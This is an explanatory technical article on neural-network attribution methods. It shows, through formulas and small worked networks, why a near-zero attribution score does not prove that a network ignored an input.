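# Does a low attribution score show that a neural network ignored an input?

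## Attribution scores and what it means to ignore an input

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might hold the brightness of each pixel in an image, the values in one row of a table of credit data, or a numerical code for each word in a text. Each pixel, column or word is a *feature*. An attribution method takes a trained network, one input and one output, and assigns each feature an *attribution score*, a number meant to express how much that feature mattered to that output. Some papers call this score "contribution" or "relevance".

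Readers usually take a large score as a sign that the prediction depends on a feature, and a score near zero as proof that the network ignored it. In 2020, Schulz, Sixt, Tombari and Landgraf objected that existing methods could not guarantee that the network had ignored a feature with a low score. Whether they were right depends on how a method calculates its scores and on which of at least four possible meanings "ignored" has.

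### A table and an image

A useful table of attribution scores needs at least two columns, one for how much each input contributes to the output and one for how sensitive the output is to that input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, and the model predicts 115,000. One natural pair of scores is 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts the investments add to the prediction. Another is 1.05 and 10, the rates of return, which reverses the ranking. Both pairs are valid, since the investor can use the rates to decide where to put the next dollar and the amounts to see where the predicted capital came from.

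For an image, the scores form a heatmap, which usually shows pixels that raise the output in red and pixels that lower it in blue. Ancona and colleagues drew such maps for a small network that reads handwritten digits. On a picture of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the ring, but occlusion did not (both methods are described below). They suggest that each pixel in the middle hardly matters by itself, because its neighbours carry the same evidence, while changing many of them at once lowers the output. If so, one of these pixels can get a low score even when the network relies heavily on the whole region.

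### The output and the baseline

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called the *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If $o_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the probability of class $c$ is $\exp(o_c) / \sum_k \exp(o_k)$. An attribution method can explain either the logit or the probability, and the choice affects the scores. For example, a feature that adds the same amount to every logit changes none of the probabilities. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature with a weak positive contribution to a class can receive a negative score when the method explains the probability. Below, $f(x)$ is the logit of the class of interest.

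Most methods also need a *baseline*, a substitute input $\bar{x}$ that stands for "feature absent", because networks cannot process an input with a missing part. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend an input for which the network's output is close to zero, such as an all-black image. Other researchers use the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, or many real examples in turn, and there is no standard choice.

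The choice of baseline can turn a high score into a low one. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated a table in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and trained a network on 2,000 rows of it. The column $X_2$ has an average value of 2. A baseline of zero gives $X_2$ a score of about 2 in a typical row, as one would hope. A baseline of column averages gives it a score near zero in the same row and for the same network, because the score now measures only how far the value is from the average.

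### How the methods compute their scores

The plainest score is the *gradient*, the partial derivative $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. It gives the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves by a tiny amount from its present value. Heatmaps of its absolute value go by the name of saliency maps. *Gradient times input* multiplies that rate by the value of the feature:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

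In the investment example the gradient gives the rates of return and gradient times input gives the dollar amounts.

*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the single derivative at $x$ by the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to $x$:

$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

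Its scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, the output at $x$ minus the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. This holds because, by the chain rule, the sum of the integrands over all features is the derivative of $f$ along the line, and integrating that derivative gives the difference in $f$ between the line's end points.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature receives one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because the first feature's value doesn't change between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature that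 already has its baseline value, however the network uses that feature.

*Occlusion* takes the idea of absence literally. It replaces one feature by its baseline value, runs the network again and records the drop:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } \bar{x}_i).$$

When people use occlusion on photographs, they usually cover a square patch rather than a single pixel, and the patch size affects the scores. In the maps that Ancona and colleagues made, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger patches. Occlusion is slow on large inputs because it needs one run of the network for every feature.

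*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, works backwards through the network. It starts with the output $f(x)$ as the "relevance" of the output unit and passes this quantity down layer by layer until it reaches the input. Let $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ sends to unit $j$ in the layer above, where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection, and let $b_j$ be the constant (the bias) that unit $j$ adds. The epsilon rule divides the relevance $r_j$ in proportion to what each unit sent:

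$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + b_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_k z_{kj} + b_j)}\; r_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Another version, the z+ rule, counts only positive contributions. With $z^{+}_{ij} = \max(0, z_{ij})$ it reads

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z^{+}_{ij}}{\sum_k z^{+}_{kj}}\; r_j.$$

The z+ rule is the positive-only setting of a wider family of rules that weight positive and negative contributions separately. In Koenen and Wright's regression, it reduced every negative score to zero, so a zero under this rule may belong to a feature that pushed the output down.

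*DeepLIFT* also proceeds backwards, but it passes down differences from a baseline. It runs the network once on $x$ and once on $\bar{x}$, starts with $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$ at the output, and divides by the change in what each unit sent:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} - \bar{z}_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} - \sum_k \bar{z}_{kj}}\; r_j.$$

Ancona and colleagues analyse DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. In most of their tests, they found that it approximated Integrated Gradients well and needed less computation. They did not find it a good approximation in networks that multiply features with one another, where it can also lose completeness.

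A single neuron illustrates the formulas. Its output is $\max(0,\; 2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 1)$, the input is $(2,1,1)$, and the baseline is all zeros. The output is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so complete scores must add up to 4.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 4 |
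| Occlusion | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP, epsilon rule ($\varepsilon$ negligible) | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 4 |

The third feature lowers the output by 1, and the z+ rule gives it exactly 0.

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to a network, the method starts from an input in which all features are absent, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's score is the average of that change over all possible orders. Here too, someone has to decide how to represent an absent feature, and Sarpong and Commey regard this as often the most consequential choice in the calculation. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of features that exact computation is infeasible for an ordinary image, so practitioners sample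 orders or use approximations.

### When the epsilon rule is just the gradient

The rows for gradient times input and the epsilon rule agree in the table, as expected. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical scores in any network whose only nonlinearities are rectified linear units (ReLUs), provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough to neglect. A ReLU is the function $\max(0,z)$, the standard nonlinearity in image networks.

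Their proof first rewrites the epsilon rule. The derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinearities. The epsilon rule uses the same sum, but replaces the slope $\sigma'(z)$ of each nonlinearity $\sigma$ with the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ of its output to its input, then multiplies the sum by the network input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so the epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input. For a sigmoid, which equals one half at $z = 0$, the ratio grows without bound near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful scores there.

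Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for networks without biases, but the proof does not need that restriction, as the neuron above illustrates with its bias of −1. Biases do affect completeness, because they receive a share of the relevance, which then never reaches the input (hence the sum of 5). A companion result, that the epsilon rule equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, does require a network without biases, as well as nonlinearities that pass through the origin.

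Because of this equivalence, a zero score from the epsilon rule in a ReLU network shows only that the feature's value is zero or that the gradient is zero at this one input, even though the rule appears to track how evidence travels through the whole network.

### Four senses of "ignored"

A feature is *unused* if the output does not depend on it for any input. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this the global functional null and write it as $f(x) = g(x_{-i})$ for all $x$, where $g$ is a function of the remaining features. They also define two weaker versions. The local version requires independence only in a neighbourhood of a given $x$, and the pointwise version requires only that the partial derivative at $x$ be zero. A gradient of zero establishes only the pointwise version.

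The remaining senses concern one example and its predicted class. They allow the logit to move as long as the same class wins.

A feature is *irrelevant* to a prediction if it appears in no minimal sufficient set of features, a definition from logic that Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. A set of features is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever happens to the rest. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. One of their examples is a function of four yes-or-no features that returns 0 at the input $(0,0,1,1)$. The only minimal sufficient sets for that prediction are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, so feature 3 is irrelevant to it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) notes that a feature irrelevant in this sense stays irrelevant if one counts only the sufficient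 sets with the fewest members.

A feature is *without effect alone* if changing it to any other value, with all other features held fixed, never changes the prediction. It is *dispensable* if the prediction stays the same when the feature is replaced with one chosen substitute, such as noise or the baseline.

For a single feature these claims run from strong to weak, and each step has a short proof.

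1. Unused implies irrelevant. Suppose an unused feature belonged to some minimal sufficient set. Since it changes nothing anywhere, the set would still fix the prediction without it, so the set was not minimal.
2. Irrelevant implies without effect alone. Suppose instead that some value of the feature, by itself, flips the prediction. A set that leaves the feature out cannot then be sufficient, because it permits exactly that flip. Every sufficient set contains the feature, including the minimal ones, and the feature is relevant.
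3. Without effect alone implies dispensable. If no value of the feature changes the prediction, the chosen substitute does not change it either.

None of the steps can be reversed. For example, logical AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. At $(0,1)$, the first input is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the second input is. The second input is therefore irrelevant at $(0,1)$, but the function still uses it, because at $(1,1)$ changing it to 0 would change the output.

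Logical OR at $(1,1)$ shows that an input can have no effect alone and still be relevant. OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1, so switching off either input alone doesn't change the result. But either input's value is also enough by itself to guarantee the result, so each forms a minimal sufficient set and is relevant. Occlusion with a baseline of zeros gives both inputs a score of 0, even though the result depends on nothing else. Something similar may be happening with the pixels inside the handwritten zero.

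For the last step, imagine a model that approves any loan application with an income of at least 20,000. An applicant earns 50,000, and the substitute is the average income, 40,000. The model approves the application with either income, so income is dispensable. It would reject the application if the income were 10,000, so income is not without effect alone. In fact, income is the only input the model uses.

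Sufficient sets also have a weakness, because their definition considers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as an age of 20 with a birth date of 1950. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) point out in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that the standard definition suits independent features but can produce a very large number of redundant explanations when constraints link the features. Someone studying how the model treats real applicants may leave out impossible inputs, but someone who wants to know what the function does will include them.

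A related mistake is to confuse whether a network uses an input with whether that input adds information the others lack. Raskutti and colleagues describe a prediction that averages two columns which always hold the same number. Each column is redundant given the other, but the function still uses both because its output responds to each.

### Why people look for low scores

Much of the interest in attribution scores comes from people who hope to find a zero, because networks often succeed by relying on features they shouldn't use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a car classifier that could score well by recognising the highway in the background. Similarly, a watermark may appear mostly on photographs of one class, or a hospital that treats the sickest patients may print its tag on every X-ray, and a network could use either to predict the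 label. The developer draws a heatmap, sees that the watermark or tag has a low score, and concludes that the network does not rely on it. For the next thousand images, the developer needs to establish something close to "unused", but occluding the tag on one X-ray can show at most that the tag is dispensable for that image.

High scores are also ambiguous. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a network that processes a watermark only to subtract it from the pixels underneath. The watermark then receives a score even though the network doesn't use it as a shortcut, and attribution methods alone cannot distinguish this from a case where it does. The same paper reports that scores depended far more on low-level properties of the test images than they should in a check on the model, which casts doubt on quality-control procedures that use heatmaps.

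The issue is most pressing for protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity, because a lender may present a score near zero as evidence of fair treatment. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, treat it as a question of relevance, meaning whether the sensitive feature can occur in some explanation of the decision. Occlusion cannot settle that question, as OR shows. Some fairness criteria do not depend on whether the model uses the column. Raskutti and colleagues describe demographic parity as requiring that predictions be statistically independent of the attribute across the population. A model that never uses the column for sex can still violate this requirement if occupation or first name carries the same information.

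## The argument that relevance scores are only relative

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced their objection in *Restricting the Flow* with the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a locomotive, while the heatmap highlights the tracks and gives the train a low score. The network may have learned to recognise trains by their tracks, or the heatmap may be wrong. Nobody has the correct scores to compare the heatmap with, and they argued that no existing method could guarantee that the network was ignoring the locomotive.

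They make two claims. The first is that, to their knowledge, only their own method's scores had a unit (bits), which they expected to allow comparisons between models, images and regions. The second is that a low score from any other method carries no guarantee. These claims need separate tests, because a score can have a unit without guaranteeing anything, and a yes-or-no answer could be a guarantee without having a unit.

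### Colours on a heatmap

Scores look relative on a heatmap because the software usually rescales them to fill the colour range. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* normalises its LRP maps of tissue samples to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a program divides all scores by the largest one in the image. A pixel with a score of 0.5 gets half the full colour in an image whose largest score is 1, but a hundredth of it in a second image whose largest score is 50. The pixel looks ignored in the second image, although it contributes as much to the logit as in the first.

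Normalisation can also shift a map's zero point, so that a neutral colour stands for a negative score. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tried a modified version of FullGrad, a gradient-based method, and got maps with negative scores everywhere. After normalisation, the same maps had both red and blue regions and looked similar to those of other methods. They also could not reproduce the appearance of the original paper's heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas. They suspect a difference in display settings, which the original paper did not document.

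Researchers can fix all of this by publishing the raw scores with a colour scale. The first claim needs a stronger argument that applies to the raw scores.

### A logit has no fixed zero

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, provide such an argument. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit $f_i(x)$. The probabilities stay the same, as noted earlier, because the new factor cancels:

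$$\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$. Since $g$ can be any function, someone could give a logit's gradient map almost any pattern without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

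A network with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose its logits are $S_1 = x_1$ and $S_2 = x_2$, and its input is $(2,1)$. Class 1 then has probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$. The feature $x_2$ scores 0 for $S_1$ under every method described above, since $S_1$ does not contain it. We can then subtract either $x_2$ or $x_1$ from both logits. The last two columns give the gradient-times-input scores for class 1.

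| Change to both logits | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Probability of class 1 | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 0.73 | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 0.73 | 2 | −1 |
| Subtract $x_1$ | 0 | $x_2 - x_1$ | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same scores if the baseline is all zeros. In all three versions, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 3 reverses the decision, so class 2 wins with probability 0.73. The score of 0 in the first row is correct for the logit, which never depends on $x_2$. But the classification does depend on $x_2$, so even proving that a logit ignores a feature would not show that the network's decision ignores it. In the last row, both features score 0 because the logit for class 1 is a constant.

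The scale of the logits is less arbitrary than their zero point. Doubling both logits in the example raises the probability of class 1 from 0.73 to 0.88, so rescaling them changes the predicted probabilities. Adding 1 to the gap between two logits multiplies the odds between the two classes by $e$, about 2.72, so the gap has a unit even though neither logit has a natural zero.

This matters because researchers often compute relevance scores from the logits. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for example, relevance propagation starts from the model's output with any final softmax layer removed. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same term to all the logits of an image classifier. This distorted the heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities.

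Training does not determine $g$ either, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that heatmaps of logits still often look sensible because a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. One can read $e^{f_i(x)}$, up to a constant, as the joint probability density of image $x$ and class $i$. Adding $g$ then changes how common the image is under this model without changing the probability of each class given the image. In their experiments, gradient maps became more structured and explanatory when they trained this implicit model to match the real data more closely, and worse when they reduced the match. If they are right, a region may score highly because it makes the picture more typical of trains, even if it does not help the network tell trains from buses.

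The choice of which input value counts as zero can also be arbitrary. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits, although the first receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the second from −1 to 0. Gradient times input gives them different heatmaps. A fully white pixel has the value 1 in the first network's input and 0 in the second's, so the white strokes of the digit score 0 in the second network whatever their gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the two networks different maps, but with a black image as the baseline it gives them the same map.

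### Scoring one class against another

The simplest remedy for the arbitrary zero of a logit is to explain the difference between two logits. A shared term $g$ cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes:

$$S_1 - S_2 = \log\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

In the example, the difference is $x_1 - x_2$ in every row of the table. Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1, which add up to log-odds of 1. Dividing the scores by $\log 2$ converts them to bits, about 2.89 and −1.44. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recommends a closely related quantity, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A value of zero means that the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

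Such scores are called contrastive because they address the question "Why P, rather than Q?" (*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, 2020). *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph of an elephant. The network's three most likely classes for the photograph were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked similar because the same characteristics identify every kind. The maps for the probabilities differed, and they highlighted the ears as the crucial difference.

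Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a similar problem. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that plain LRP produces almost the same map for different classes. (Some propagation rules also lose information from the later layers, as a later section discusses.) The paper's remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second map in which the target class's score is spread evenly over the other classes. But *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small network in which spreading the score evenly reduces a hidden unit's relevance to zero, and the relevance ends up on the wrong input.

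Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 to weight the rival classes by how likely they are. If $\phi_i^s$ is the score of feature $i$ for the logit of class $s$, the weighted score for the target class $t$ is

$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{f_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{f_k}}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so a term shared by all the logits cancels. For gradients, the result is the gradient of the probability $p_t$ divided by $p_t(1-p_t)$. This divisor is about 0.2 when $p_t$ is 0.73 but only 0.0001 when $p_t$ is 0.9999, so a method that explains the probability directly can give every feature a tiny raw score when the network is very confident.

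Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. On nine image networks, they changed each pixel by at most 0.003 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its score. Changes based on the ordinary gradient raised the logit, while changes based on the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. Subtracting the plain average of the other classes did not help, because each one gets only a tiny weight when there are many classes.

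Eriksson and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM, which scores regions by the activations of a late layer and their gradients, on photographs of birds where the network gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. On average, the second class had a 0.288 share of the top two classes' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions with negative scores for the second class, which should have reduced that class's share. With ordinary scores the share rose to 0.402, while with weighted contrastive scores it fell to 0.199. Part of the rise may come from blurring, which could push an uncertain choice towards one half, but both methods blurred the same number of pixels. The comparison is good evidence that contrastive scores are better than ordinary ones at identifying what separates the leading classes.

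A contrastive score of zero still doesn't show that the network ignored a feature. For example, a network could have logits $10x_3 + x_1$ and $10x_3 + x_2$ for two species of elephant and a constant logit of 5 for a rhinoceros, where $x_3$ represents the trunk. At the input $(2,1,1)$, the trunk supports both elephants equally, so its weighted gradient is about 0.02, compared with 1 for $x_1$. But if $x_3$ drops to 0, the logits become 2, 1 and 5, and the network predicts the rhinoceros with a probability of 0.94.

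### What conservation fixes

Defenders of relevance propagation can reply that its scores have always had a fixed reference point. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and they require the scores to add up to the output $f(x)$. They assume a classifier with a single output that is positive when it detects the object and negative when it does not. An output of zero means the classifier is undecided, and each score measures a contribution relative to that state. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 first.

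The defence works for a classifier of this kind because adding $g(x)$ to its only output would change its decisions, so the softmax argument does not apply. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar case for completeness when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. If the premium is in dollars, so are the scores, and a score of 3 means 3 dollars for every customer.

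The defence is weaker when the scores explain one logit among many, because a logit's zero point is arbitrary. Conservation requires the scores to add up to the logit, and all three versions of the two-logit network satisfy it, with scores that add up to 2, 1 and 0. Explaining the difference $x_1 - x_2$ instead restores the setting that Bach and colleagues assumed, since that difference is zero exactly when the two classes are equally likely.

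Even then, the total does not determine the individual scores, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge. They write that conservation alone makes a decomposition neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. One of their own examples divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, which gives every feature the same sign as the prediction. They also discuss a Taylor approximation, which multiplies the gradient at a chosen point on the decision boundary by the distance from that point to the input. Applied to $x_1 - x_2$ at $(2,1)$, these ideas give very different scores:

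| Way of dividing the output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Taylor from the nearest boundary point, $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Taylor from the boundary point $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The function, the input and the total are the same in every row, yet $x_2$ counts as evidence against class 1, evidence for it, or no evidence. Bach and colleagues prefer a boundary point close to the input, which favours the third row over the fourth, but that preference is an additional choice.

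Real networks also don't conserve relevance exactly. Biases absorb some of it, and according to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), transformers, the usual architecture for language models, also break conservation when they normalise activations and when they apply attention, which computes from the input how much each part of it should influence the others. Some rules for transformers therefore treat the attention weights as constants. Under these rules, an input that matters only because it directs attention to other parts of the input gets no relevance for that effect.

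Another defence is that many uses need only a ranking. A developer deciding which part of an image to inspect first does not need units, and dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. However, adding a shared term to the logits can change that order. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits in the original example gives $x_2$ a score of 5 for class 1, which puts it above $x_1$, whose score is still 2. Contrastive scores avoid this problem, but a ranking always puts some feature last, even when the network uses them all.

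The claim about units is therefore too broad. Scores take the unit of the output, such as dollars or log-odds, and Zintgraf and colleagues had already published scores in bits in 2017. A narrower point about the zero still holds. It is arbitrary for a single logit, and in many other cases it depends on a baseline or boundary point.

### Zero bits without a guarantee

The claim about guarantees does not depend on units, as the method of Zintgraf and colleagues illustrates. It estimates the probability of class $c$ with feature $i$ unknown, by averaging the network's predictions over possible values of that feature. The score is the change in log-odds,

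$$\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1-p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1-p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})},$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. The base-2 logarithm makes the unit bits, although these are bits of evidence for a class, whereas the bits of Schulz and colleagues measure how much information passes through a noisy layer.

Suppose a network behaves like the logical OR described earlier, giving class 1 a probability of 0.99 when OR returns 1 and 0.01 otherwise. At $(1,1)$, replacing either input alone leaves the probability at 0.99, so the average over replacement values is also 0.99. Both inputs therefore score exactly 0 bits, although both are relevant.

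Schulz and colleagues were objecting to a reading that researchers had published, that a score at or near zero means the feature mattered little or not at all to the decision. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP as indicating whether a variable speaks for a decision, against it, or is "rather uninvolved and irrelevant". *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), on classifying tumours, states that features with values close to 0 are expected to play little or no role in the classification. Zintgraf and colleagues take a small difference to mean that the feature was not important for the decision. Bach and colleagues define positive scores as evidence for the object and negative scores as evidence against it, but do not define zero. One could fairly answer on their behalf that a zero means "no net evidence" and that they did not offer it as proof of non-use.

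Schulz and colleagues guarantee only that the prediction does not need the information from regions that still score zero bits after their method, IBA, has replaced part of the network's activations with noise. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) repeat this guarantee for lung scans of Covid-19 patients in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*. But Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use such a region when there is no noise. At best, a score of zero bits would show that the network can make its prediction without the locomotive, not that the unmodified network ignores it.

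## Small networks in which an input that matters scores zero

In a network with one or two inputs, anyone can work out the output for every possible input and so be certain which inputs the network uses. The table lists six functions that a few ReLUs can compute, all with a baseline of zero. Each method gives a score of 0 in at least two rows, although the function uses the input in every row. The last column gives a change to the input that proves the function uses it.

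| Function | Evaluated at | Feature | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Shapley value | Proof of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $2$ | $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $x$ to 0: output 1 → 0 |
| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | both to 0: output 1 → 0 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1,3)$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | $x_2$ to 0: output 1 → 0 |
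| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | $2.5$ | $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $x$ to 1: output 0 → 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1-x_2)$ | $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | $x_1$ to 2: output 0 → 0.8 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $0$ | $x$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $x$ to 1: output 1 → 0 |

### Saturation

The first function, from Sundararajan and colleagues, equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, or *saturated*, so the gradient is 0. But the output rises from 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, to 1 at the input, and only $x$ could have caused the increase. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a feature to get a non-zero score whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

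Gradients and gradient times input both violate this requirement, but Integrated Gradients satisfies it. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem and gives $x$ a score of 1, but LRP's epsilon rule gives it zero. The epsilon rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and here the constant 1 in the formula is a bias that absorbs all the relevance before any reaches $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues write that both DeepLIFT and LRP avoid the problem because they take one large step from a baseline instead of measuring the slope at a point, which is true of DeepLIFT but not of the epsilon rule.

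The output is constant for all values of $x$ near 2, so $x$ passes both the pointwise test of Raskutti and colleagues and their stricter local test. Neither test shows that the network ignores $x$.

### Redundancy

Let $g(x_1,x_2) = \min(1, x_1+x_2)$, which equals the logical OR described earlier when the inputs are 0 or 1. At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, where $g$ is flat, so both gradients are 0. When there is only one input, occlusion can move it out of a flat region and change the output. Here occlusion also gives both inputs 0, as it did for OR, because setting either one to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged.

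*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad to explain the problem. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier does not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes both look innocent. Sensitivity-n, a test covered below, removes several features together.

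Integrated Gradients gives each input of $g$ a score of 0.5, because the sum reaches 1 halfway along the path and both slopes are 1 until then. But it can still give a score of 0 to an input that works together with another. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$. On the straight path from $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

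Both are defensible ways of sharing out credit. But the score of 0 for $x_2$ would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that the network ignored $x_2$, since replacing $x_2$ alone with its baseline value changes the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion, which fails on $g$, correctly gives $x_2$ a nonzero score here.

### Return to the baseline value

The fourth function is a bump. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, falls back to 0 at $x=2$ and stays there. Suppose $x$ is the dose of a drug, the output is the predicted benefit, and a patient received a dose of 2.5. All three ReLUs are active, and their slopes of 1, −2 and 1 add up to 0, so the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients adds a rise of 1 to a fall of 1, which also gives 0. Occlusion gives 0 too, because the predicted benefit is the same at a dose of 2.5 as at no dose. Yet cutting the dose to 1 would raise the predicted benefit from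 0 to 1.

A defender can reply that 0 is the correct score. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline, and in this model an overdose does exactly as much good as no drug. Completeness also requires this score, because the only feature must receive the whole difference $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, which is 0. With a baseline of 1, the score would be −1, the benefit lost through the overdose.

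The reply is right about what the method computes. The zero means that the model predicts the same benefit at two particular doses. The calculation doesn't support the conclusion that the model ignores the dose, because that is also a claim about every other dose.

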